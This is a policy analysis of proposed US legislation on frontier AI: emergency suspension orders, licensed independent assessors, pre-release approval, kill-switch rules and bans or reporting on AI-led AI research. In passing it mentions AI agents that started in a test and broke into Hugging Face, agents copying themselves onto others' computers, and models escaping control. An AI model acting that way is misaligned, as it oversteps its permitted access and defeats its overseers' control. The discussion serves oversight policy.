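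But fast AI research does not by itself meet the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. Like California's law, the bill requires a foreseeable risk of a single disastrous incident in which a model helps with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. No clause mentions automated research or self-improvement, though a planned revision would add provisions on the subject.

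Automated research could still count indirectly. The definition covers the "development" of a frontier model, and the model that causes the incident need not be the one that did the research. If an internal model were training its successor with hardly any human checks, and tests suggested that the successor might escape and do enormous damage, an IVO could reasonably treat that practice as a catastrophic risk. The IVO would have to connect the research to a foreseeable incident, and a general worry that progress had become too fast for anyone to follow would probably not be enough.

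The company could therefore go from doubling its research speed to multiplying it by five without having to tell Commerce, as long as it judged the risk of a listed incident to be low. The IVO might notice the change, but the bill doesn't require it to measure research speed. The benefit test could also be especially easy to pass, because the company could claim that its research model would lead to valuable successors and new medicines.

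### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The process would have six steps:

1. **Referral.** An IVO that found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary, who could also act without a referral.
2. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination, then gives the company notice and a chance to fix the problem and respond. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary can skip this step but must explain why in writing. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts at most 45 days.
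3. **Hearing.** The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. **Final order.** This requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding on current facts.
5. **Lifting the order.** The Secretary must lift it once the company meets the stated conditions or the risk has passed, and must answer a company's request to lift it within 14 days.
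6. **Courts.** The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal. The court can overturn an order that is arbitrary or unlawful, but suing does not suspend it.

If a company received a provisional order on 1 June and asked for a hearing on 11 June, the Secretary would have to decide by 11 July. The provisional order would lapse on 16 July, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final one. No court could review the evidence for the order before then, although the company could bring a constitutional claim. A company could lose the use of its best model for about six weeks on the decision of one official, whose department would also run the hearing. But the Secretary couldn't repeat a provisional order unless the facts were materially different.

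Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, or $900 million over a 90-day order, and anyone who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years. These are the only penalties in the bill that would clearly worry a very rich company.

"Imminent" is a weaker limit than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, that chance has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A judge might well insist on a narrower reading, given the word "emergency" and the steps above. If a judge accepted the literal reading, the Secretary would have some of the early power that Fathom wants, but could only order a company to stop, with no milder way to push it to improve its plan.

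An order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs or weights. A company therefore couldn't avoid the order by having the suspended model generate training data for a successor. But the order probably wouldn't cover a successor if the suspended model had only designed it and written its training code.

### When would the duties start?

The current Congress ends before the new one convenes on 3 January 2027, a date that Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, give. The sponsors would then have to introduce the bill again. If Congress passed the same text and the president signed it on 1 March 2027, the dates would be:

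| Date | What would start |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Transparency reports for new releases, 24-hour reports to law enforcement, and the power to issue emergency orders |
| By 28 August 2027 | Commerce's rules for frameworks and IVOs, and its channels for incident and internal-use reports |
| By about the end of November 2027 | First summaries of risk from internal use |
| By 1 March 2028 | Published frameworks, registration, and the hiring of auditors |
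| One year after Commerce licenses the first available IVO | Very large developers must have hired an IVO |

Transparency reports would come first because the bill sets no starting date for them. Emergency orders would be available the same day. However, the Secretary would need to appoint the new Under Secretary quickly because the bill requires the two to consult.

IVO assessments would start last, and the bill sets no deadline for Commerce to issue the first licence. If Commerce issued one in December 2027, the largest developers would have until December 2028 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not appear until mid-2029. Lifland and colleagues expect automated systems to replace human AI researchers in 2027. If they are even roughly right, IVOs would first assess these companies after the automation that made assessment urgent. A developer could hire an assessor sooner, but the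 bill would not require it to. Congress could fix much of this delay by setting a deadline for the first licences and giving developers less than a year after that to hire an IVO.

### Would the assessors be independent enough?

King calls the bill "the most promising legislative proposal to date" for frontier AI risks, mainly because of the IVOs. He expects that competition for clients will attract engineers from AI companies and experts from government safety institutes, and will reward assessors who do good work quickly.

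However, the company under assessment chooses and pays the IVO, and it may prefer one with a reputation for finding little wrong. King responds that Commerce could revoke the licence of an IVO that did biased or shoddy work. The bill supports this, since an IVO could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix. This would give IVOs good reason to record their doubts. The Under Secretary could also order a further assessment to check an IVO's findings.

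However, licensing would be nearly the only way to hold IVOs accountable, because the bill protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries that an IVO caused through wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Fathom describes IVOs as "accountable for real-world outcomes", which is hard to reconcile with that protection. Supporters would probably reply that few firms would assess such models if one mistake could bankrupt them. That is plausible, but a careless IVO would have little to fear unless an official was willing to act.

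*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) raises a different objection, drawn from accounting, that oversight starts too late without truly independent checks and records that companies make at the time. The bill partly addresses this by giving auditors and IVOs access to records, systems and staff, and by making the IVO's work continuous. But it mostly requires companies to keep finished reports and the material behind them. It does not expressly require them to log, as the work happens, what an internal model does or why managers let it continue. An auditor who arrived a year later could read only what the company had chosen to write down. The Under Secretary could probably require such logs in the minimum rules for frameworks, and they would be among the most useful records for a company whose models do much of its research.

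## Who should have the power to stop a dangerous model?

Most proposals before Congress would have frontier models tested before release, but they differ on what happens after a bad result. OpenAI would let the developer decide whether to release the model. Anthropic's draft bill would make the government persuade a judge to block the release, and the strictest bills would keep a model off the market until officials were satisfied. A short mandatory delay with a quick court hearing would probably work better than either extreme, because advice alone can't stop a release and a full licensing system gives officials a power that is easy to abuse.

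### OpenAI: evaluate, but don't block

OpenAI's June blueprint would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the staff and expertise to do it. CAISI would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend fixes. The developer would publish the findings and explain its response, but it would still decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty, even if CAISI was late because it had too few people or computers.

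Fatima Faisal Khan, who reviewed the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that an evaluator with no power to refuse permission amounts to a well-funded government test team with a disclosure rule. Bad publicity before a release and liability after it may be enough to deter a company from causing most harms, but they are much less useful against a catastrophe, because a lawsuit cannot undo it.

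Khan also objects to the deadline because it makes the rule weakest when CAISI is busiest. If CAISI can evaluate two models a month and five companies each finish one in March, three could release their models without a completed evaluation. Faster AI research would make such months more common. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of automatic permission for the developer.

More money would help, but it might not be enough. The June House draft implied a budget of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects computing to be a fairly small part of the cost, since testing a model takes far less computing than training one. The harder problems are hiring experts who could earn much more at AI companies and setting up classified computing facilities.

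OpenAI also wants to stop federal agencies from using frontier models that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. That would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate. As worded, though, the rule would not bar a model that did badly in its evaluation.

As Khan acknowledges, the design has the advantage that no single official can keep a model from the public. There are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, so a veto on that ground would rest on tests that experts dispute.

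### Anthropic: ask a judge

Unlike OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic's June framework would let the government block a dangerous release. Anthropic also wanted safeguards against misuse of that power, and suggested policymakers could start with a lighter approach and adapt it as models and evaluators improved. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, thought even stricter regulation might be necessary later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

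By early November, Anthropic had turned these ideas into a draft bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. A law firm's note, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), describes how the government could stop a model:

1. An outside evaluator registered with the Commerce Department finds an "imminent enumerated risk" and reports it within 72 hours.
2. Commerce decides whether to act. No other federal agency may suspend the model.
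3. Commerce asks a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model's release or use.
4. The judge can do so only if there is a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Only three sources of risk count: biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control of the model.

Anthropic's draft is much weaker than the aviation rules that Amodei used as his template. An aircraft maker has to show the Federal Aviation Administration that a new design is safe before airlines can fly it. Under the draft, a developer could release a model unless the Commerce Department showed a judge that it was dangerous, so the burden of proof would fall on the government.

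Commerce would have the heavy burden of convincing a judge that unprecedented harm was a real near-term risk, while the developer's experts argued the opposite. Baker Botts points out that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed has caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. Automated AI research, one of the four risks in Anthropic's June framework, is not among the grounds for halting a model.

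Amodei's outline of 30 November, as described by Common Dreams, is tougher. It would let the government block models after independent testing. It would also require companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. Those thresholds would again put the burden of proof on the developer.

### The Senate talks: a duty of care

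Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar have been revising a bill that Thune and Klobuchar introduced in 2023, according to WLRN. In mid-September they were considering a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. Reuters reported that the Commerce Secretary could ask a developer to prove it was meeting this duty and send government auditors to test its products.

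Courts usually judge whether a company was careful only after someone gets hurt. Under this proposal, the secretary could put that question to a developer before anything had gone wrong, and the developer would have to answer it.

Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable". A vague standard lets expectations rise as safety methods improve, without Congress having to pass another law. But a developer might not know whether it had done enough until an official or a judge told it.

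Government auditors would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a developer chooses and pays its own assessor. Khan makes a similar case in her comments on OpenAI's plan, arguing that because there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover, the government might be able to start testing them itself sooner than it could build an industry of private assessors.

The senators had not settled how the government would block a release. One option was to involve the federal courts, where companies could challenge the decision.

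### The AI Kill Switch Act: shut a system down after release

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the rules. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day, twice the maximum in the FRONTIER Act.

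The bill has large gaps. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that it covers a system only if the computing for training cost more than $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, so the bill, read literally, would miss the newest and probably most capable models unless officials treated each one as part of an existing product.

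The bill would also not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it. It covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve a system the company offers to others. OpenAI's agents started inside a test and used an unreleased model.

A shutdown order works best for a model that runs on the company's own servers, where the company can cut off access. It can do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, or about an agent that has copied itself to someone else's computers. Anthropic lists infrastructure for containing or shutting down such agents among the ideas that need much more work.

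### Review or approval before release

Representative Josh Gottheimer announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September, which would ask NIST for guidelines on tracking and controlling AI agents. His separate November bill with Mike Lawler would require the National Security Agency to review certain models before release, making the early access in Trump's June order compulsory. The NSA would be better suited to reviewing hacking risks than the risk of engineered viruses, because it knows more about hacking. A developer might also struggle to contest a finding if the evidence was classified. It is unclear whether a bad review would stop a release.

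Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part. A developer that cooperated fully would meet this condition even if its model got a bad result, so the bill seems closer to compulsory testing than to licensing.

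The SAFE AI Act would give officials more control. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline in November and a discussion draft in early December. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal use and release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties.

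Maloy, a Republican, argues in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use. The burden of proof would therefore normally fall on the developer. The sponsors also want the secretary to have an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That power would start well before most of the bill's other measures, so the secretary would at first have few of the new tests to help decide when to use it.

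Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced the same week, would create a full licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator would rely on independent verification organizations, the licensed private assessors that also appear in the FRONTIER Act, instead of testing models itself.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing both AI companies and their riskiest systems. Under her framework, Congress would have to approve a charter for any AI company worth at least $1 billion, and the charter would need reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would also have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework is not yet a bill and does not define an "AI company". A company whose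 right to operate depended on a vote in Congress would have good reason to avoid annoying the majority party, even if its models were safe.

The table is ordered roughly from the least government power over a release to the most. It leaves out Jayapal's framework, which is mainly about licensing companies.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | Before or after release | Who has to prove the case | How a developer can appeal |
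|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blueprint | The developer | CAISI's tests and recommendations | Before | Nobody, but the developer must explain its response | No order to appeal against |
| Anthropic draft bill | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Signs of a near-term catastrophe of a listed kind | Either | The government | Probably to a higher court |
| Senate talks, as of September | Not settled | The developer's proof of its precautions, and government tests | Either | The developer, on its precautions | Federal court |
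| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Incident reports | After | Probably the department | Probably by suing the department |
| Gottheimer–Lawler bill | The NSA reviews, but a veto is unclear | The NSA's review | Before | Unclear | Unclear |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Department of Energy runs the tests | Whether the developer took part | Before | The developer | Probably by suing the department |
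| SAFE AI Act draft | The Commerce Secretary | Government tests against government standards | Before, with emergency orders later | Normally the developer | The sponsors promise due process |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in Commerce | Private assessors' evaluations | Before | The developer | Probably by suing the regulator |

The two kinds of court review in the last column protect developers to very different degrees. Companies can usually challenge a federal agency's final decision in court even if the law provides no special appeal. But the judge then tends to ask whether the decision was lawful and reasonable, which is an easier test for the agency to meet than proving its case from the beginning. Anthropic's draft would make Commerce go to a judge first, which would protect developers much more than a right to sue afterwards.

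### A model two weeks from release

Suppose an evaluation on 1 March shows that a new model can find unknown flaws in software that power companies use and write working attacks, and that a simple trick gets around its safeguards. The developer plans to release the model on 15 March.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI might recommend that the developer strengthen the safeguards and, for now, give the model only to trusted security firms. A careful company would probably agree. But if a competitor planned to launch on 16 March, the developer might block the one trick CAISI had found and release the model anyway. It would have to publish the findings and explain its decision, and attackers could read them too.

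Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who considered the risk imminent would have to tell Commerce by 4 March. Commerce would then have 11 days to check the result and persuade a judge. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within days in an emergency, so the court might not take long. Proving the danger would be harder. A long blackout in a large city could easily cost more than $1 billion, but the developer could argue that power companies would fix the flaws first or that its improved safeguards would work.

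If the model instead helped criminals steal $20 million at a time from small companies, the case would be even weaker. It might fail if the final text, like California's law, counted only the damage from a single incident.

Under the MONITOR Act, the developer could not release the model on 15 March without approval. If the developer took until June to satisfy the regulator, criminals would have to wait three months for this model. Security firms that wanted to use it to find and repair the same flaws would also have to wait, unless the regulator allowed a limited release. The delay could be just as long if the evaluation was wrong and the model was safe.

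The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not apply at all, because the model would have no customers and no revenue.

### Licences, court orders and delay

The best argument for prior approval is that some harms are irreversible. If a company runs a closed model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model a week after launch, and an order to do so may still prevent most of the damage. But nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, or instructions for making a virus after a user has saved them. The argument is therefore stronger for open-weight models and biological risks than for a closed model that might be misused gradually.

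Prior approval also changes a developer's incentive to test its model. When the government has to prove danger, a developer may prefer not to look too hard for evidence that could end up in court. Under prior approval the developer has to prove safety, which gives it a reason to run thorough tests and share the results, but also to choose tests it expects to pass.

The main danger is that a licensing system gives officials leverage over every launch, even of safe models. An official who wanted a company to drop its limits on surveillance could delay approval of its next model until it gave in. This worry is realistic because Defense Secretary Hegseth blocked Anthropic from certain military contracts in a dispute over such limits. Anthropic's draft would reduce the risk by barring every agency except Commerce from suspending a model, and by requiring Commerce to give its reasons to a judge.

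Honest officials can be too cautious as well. People blame a regulator for approving a product that does harm, but they rarely notice the benefits lost when it delays a good one. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year and each month of delay costs $500 million per model. An extra month of review for every model would cost $10 billion a year, which would be worthwhile if it prevented a $100 billion disaster more often than once a decade.

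Court orders limit these abuses and delays, but a government that might lose in court may wait for stronger evidence. With a dangerous model, that evidence could be an attack. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

The choice between these designs depends largely on what should happen while it is unclear whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI's blueprint lets the developer release the model if the evaluation is late, while a licensing system makes the developer wait. Congress could instead have a serious finding automatically delay release for, say, 30 days. The developer could then release the model unless Commerce had persuaded a judge to extend the delay. In the cyberattack example, a delay starting on 15 March would end on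 14 April. Khan's limited extension and the FRONTIER Act's temporary emergency orders are steps in this direction, although Commerce, not a judge, would decide whether to extend the Act's orders.

Officials could still misuse an automatic delay by claiming to find a serious danger in every model from a company they disliked. Congress could make that harder by letting only an independent evaluator trigger the delay, based on published criteria. Congress would also need to decide whether the delay applied to internal use. If it didn't, the developer could spend those 30 days using the dangerous model to build the next one.

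## Which proposals regulate AI-led AI research itself?

Some proposals would make companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI. Others would impose limits once AI's contribution passed a threshold, and a few would ban AI-led research outright. Reporting is the most workable for now, because officials can learn something from a rough measure, whereas a ban enforced with prison sentences needs a precise definition of what is illegal, which nobody has written yet. The Sanders–Casar ban could outlaw models that companies already sell, even though Representative Ro Khanna, who supports it, thinks the AI he wants to ban does not exist yet.

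### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in late August 2026. According to MeriTalk, Whitesides said Washington was "essentially flying blind" on how fast companies were handing AI development to AI.

The bill would use CAISI's testing agreements to get this information. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), the government could not sign an agreement to test a frontier model before release unless the developer promised to disclose, on request, how far AI had helped to build it. Officials could ask for information such as:

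- any measure of AI's contribution that the company already keeps for its own purposes;
- an estimate of how much of the work AI did without human review;
- the method behind that estimate.

The tests would also have to cover the model's ability to do AI research on its own, and officials would track how that ability changed from model to model.

Anthropic could answer the first request with its automation index, and OpenAI with its count of agent workdays. Officials couldn't compare the two figures directly, but they could see whether each was rising and ask how the company had produced it.

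Harrigan's office stressed that testing would stay voluntary and that companies would face no new mandates, MeriTalk reports. This probably makes the bill easier to pass, but it also means a company could decline testing if it doesn't want to reveal how it does research. Today CAISI can test such a company's model for hacking ability anyway. Under the bill it would have to refuse to run that test alone, so the government could lose the hacking test too.

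The disclosures could also come too late. They would cover how a company built the model under test, not what the model did afterwards. Suppose CAISI tested a model in March that people had mostly built, and that model then did most of the research on its successor. CAISI might not learn this until the successor came up for testing. A model that the company never planned to release might never be tested. This gap is strange because *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides) justifies the bill partly by noting that the public doesn't always see the laboratories' most advanced systems. The condition also applies only when the government enters into an agreement, so it might not affect the agreements CAISI signed in May.

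### Reports that companies could not refuse

In its August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes requiring developers to file confidential quarterly reports with the federal government on how far they have automated AI research and how people oversee the work. The reports would centre on measures that an auditor could check, and companies would have to report any material change within four business days. In October the group proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026).

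The blueprint would fill a large gap in California's law, which doesn't require companies to report faster research as such. The four-day rule also matters because a quarterly report might not reach officials until January if the share of research that AI leads jumped from 26 to 50 percent in early October. But somebody would have to define "material", since companies could otherwise treat a steady rise of five points a month as a series of small changes.

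The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's June blueprint would make CAISI responsible for measuring recursive self-improvement. By September, OpenAI also wanted shared measures of progress towards it. These would let officials compare companies, which they could not easily do under the Whitesides–Harrigan bill.

A framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, would require developers to promptly report material safety incidents, including loss of control over agents, failures of critical safeguards and "unsafe recursive self-improvement", according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Incident reporting would work well for a single event, such as an agent starting an unauthorised training run. It is harder to apply to a process that builds up over months. If a company gradually stops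 reading its agents' code, for example, it is unclear when the incident occurs.

Representative Lori Trahan's planned revision of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for RSI, according to a Politico report summarised by Lau and colleagues. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Audits would improve on the other reporting proposals, because even an honest company can easily misjudge how much it has automated. However, if Trahan keeps the July bill's revenue tests, the audits could still miss a well-funded laboratory with no sales.

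### Thresholds in the companies' own policies

Companies already have thresholds for automated AI research that Congress could copy into law. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 each contain two.

| Company | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI dramatically accelerates progress, for which the company has used a doubling of the pace as its test. Since July 2026 it has excluded cases where overall progress is steady or slowing. |
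| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI research is fully automated, as shown either by an AI scientist better than any human or by a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. |
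| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that is trying to improve AI, at roughly the same cost. |

If METR is right that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, the company is roughly at its own acceleration threshold and arguably past Google DeepMind's, but far from a fivefold pace. A law could therefore restrict Anthropic today or not for years, depending on whose definition Congress copied.

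Even with an agreed threshold, whether the limits applied could depend on who had the burden of proof. Suppose a law imposed limits at a factor of two. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was just under that, but the range of uncertainty extended well above it. The limits would not apply if the government had to prove that the company had passed the threshold, but they would if the company had to prove that it had not.

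Waiting for firm evidence would also be risky at the higher thresholds. At a fivefold pace, a regulator that waited three months to confirm the acceleration would allow as much progress as fifteen months brought at the old pace.

A law that applied only once AI research was fully automated could miss most of the speed-up. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report because its argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

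Congress could avoid relying on a single number by adding duties in steps. For instance, a company might have to admit outside evaluators when its research speed-up plausibly exceeded 1.5, and get permission before letting AI train a new frontier model without human review. The first duty is light enough to impose even when the evidence is uncertain. The permission requirement would not depend on speed, so disputes about METR's methods would not affect it.

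### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. They would help with any of these thresholds because they could see things that a quarterly report would probably leave out, such as whether engineers read an agent's code before approving it.

A law would have to specify who employs the evaluators and to whom they report. Anthropic decided how much of METR's findings the public could read. Khanna wants independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory to report directly to a new federal agency. This would give companies less control over unfavorable findings, but the agency would need staff who could understand the auditors' reports.

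Evaluators can limit AI-led research only if somebody has the power to act on their findings. Amodei's November principles include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, so he envisages such a power. But enforcing those limits would depend on measuring speed accurately, and METR's own estimates varied widely with the method.

### The Sanders–Casar ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September, would ban superintelligence and any other AI system with at least one of six "precursor" traits.

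The sponsors narrowed their description of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. In early September, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included systems that could match or exceed people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. A model as good as people at coding, mathematics and translation might have qualified. Under the 23 September release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system has to exceed people across "most domains". Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity.

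The list of precursors makes the bill broad again. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill, which defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first on the list is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with this ability, even for internal use. It uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

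Casar describes the target more narrowly. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he said the bill would halt AI's capacity to develop new AI "instead of humans" and told reporters it was aimed at recursive self-improvement (RSI). But AI can greatly accelerate research without replacing the researchers. A tool that tripled every engineer's output might well violate the ban even if the engineers stayed in charge.

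Reason argues that the ban would cover today's models, because its own sponsors announced that AI "can automate research to build smarter AI". A defence lawyer could reply that automating a process means automating all of it, which no company has done. American courts often resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, so this reading might succeed. But a careful company would not rely on it, because its staff could face up to 20 years in prison for breaking the ban, whether intentionally or recklessly.

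After the pause, companies would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Supporters could say that a broad pause is useful because companies could work around a narrow ban. But a broad pause would stop useful systems along with dangerous ones. The technology think tank ITIF (2026) called a ban on advances in AI a "profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medicine and science.

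Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would ban only RSI. Reason reports that when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill. A shorter bill that kept that bill's definition would have the same problem.

### Khanna and El-Sayed

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. It would also ban models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) bases these details on CNBC's account of a summary, and Crowell & Moring still described the bill as a plan on 18 November. The rule on self-improvement is more like a licensing system than a permanent ban, because the agency could approve the activity later.

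Staff who disabled safeguards or logging, or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system, would face criminal penalties. These offences are much easier to define than recursive self-improvement. A prosecutor could prove that an engineer switched off logging without having to prove that a model improved itself.

In IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, Khanna defines the target as AI that people no longer train, or "AI that can train itself". He said nobody has this capability now. He also said the Sanders–Casar bill would target it, but this conflicts with the account of the bill's sponsors, who described automated research as something models can already do. Khanna seems to mean full autonomy, while the bill's text covers much more.

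His wording also has a loophole. If one model trains a different and better model, a company could argue that neither has improved *itself* and that it used one product to build another. The final text would need to cover successors explicitly.

A framework from Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, avoids this difficulty. Crowell & Moring describe it as a ban on superintelligence and on AI systems that design more capable AI systems, together with an independent safety agency and mandatory reporting of breaches. The ban as described would cover an AI that designs its own successor. The description doesn't specify how much of the design an AI may contribute before the ban applies, which is the main question for a company that already uses AI throughout its research.

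### From finishing code to training a successor

Four uses of AI illustrate the differences. A company might have a model complete code as an engineer types, run experiments that a person chose, choose the experiments, or train its successor with nobody reviewing the work.

| What the AI does | Reporting rules | A threshold at twice the old pace | Sanders–Casar | Khanna's description | El-Sayed's framework |
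|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes code | A small part of the company's figures | Almost certainly below it | Legal only if the model lacks the banned capacity | Legal | Legal |
| Runs experiments a person chose | The company reports it, including any part without human review | Depends on the total speed-up | Illegal if it greatly accelerates research | Legal | Probably legal |
| Chooses the experiments | The company reports it | Depends on the total speed-up | Probably illegal | Probably legal while people train the model | Could be illegal |
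| Trains its successor unreviewed | The company reports it but can continue | Could still be below it if progress is slow | Almost certainly illegal | Illegal without approval | Illegal if AI also designed the successor |

The four examples don't fit the Sanders–Casar column well because they describe what a company does with a model, while that bill is about what the model *can* do. A company that used a very capable model only to complete code could break the ban. So could a hospital that ran the same model on its own servers to summarise patients' notes, because the bill covers possession.

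The threshold has the opposite weakness. It measures the speed of research, which is a separate danger from lack of oversight. It could therefore miss a slow process that never doubles the pace of research but in which nobody checks what the successor has learned.

Whether software runs experiments is a poor test for deciding which AI research to regulate. An ordinary script can try 20 settings overnight, and engineers have used simple search programs to choose the next setting for more than a decade. A law against software that chooses experiments would cover those programs too, unless it distinguished adjusting a number from deciding which research idea is worth a month's work. That difference is real, but it would be hard to define in law.

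The clearest case is AI agents training a successor without human review, though even then an executive would probably approve the spending, because a frontier training run costs so much. The executive may not know why the agents chose the data or changed the training method, and those decisions affect whether the new model is safe.

A more workable definition would list the decisions for which a person must be responsible. Congress could require a company to get a named employee's approval, after an independent check, each time it wants to start a large training run, give agents new permissions, or change the systems that monitor them. AI could still write the code and suggest the experiments. The law would have to define "large" and "independent", which is hard, but it would not have to define recursive self-improvement.

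### What officials could measure

The share of work that AI does without human review comes closest to measuring oversight, and the Whitesides–Harrigan bill would let officials ask for an estimate of it. But a company could truthfully report a share of zero even if its reviewers had little time to check each change. Suppose 50 engineers review 1,000 changes a day, or 20 each. If AI agents start producing 10,000 changes a day, each engineer has to review 200, which leaves less than two and a half minutes per change in an eight-hour day.

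A company could also lower the unreviewed share by adding trivial work to the count. If agents make 100 of 200 important decisions without review, the unreviewed share is 50 percent. Counting another 800 minor edits that people did review lowers it to 10 percent, although people control no more of the research than before. Officials would need to weight the work by importance or ask separately about the most important decisions.

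The research speed-up is closer to what worries people about acceleration, but nobody can observe how fast the company would have gone without AI. The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline. If a law applied only when research became twice as fast as in the previous year, and the pace rose by half every year, the law would never apply, even though research would be about five times as fast after four years. A fixed baseline would avoid this, but it would eventually count progress unrelated to AI, such as progress from a larger supply of chips.

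Computing power given to AI agents is the most physical of the three measures, because running many agents takes many chips, and chips leave records. However, the same chips may run an agent in the morning and an experiment the agent designed in the afternoon, so the company has to decide which use to count. A cap would also weaken over time, as a threshold for training compute does, because better algorithms get more work out of the same chips.

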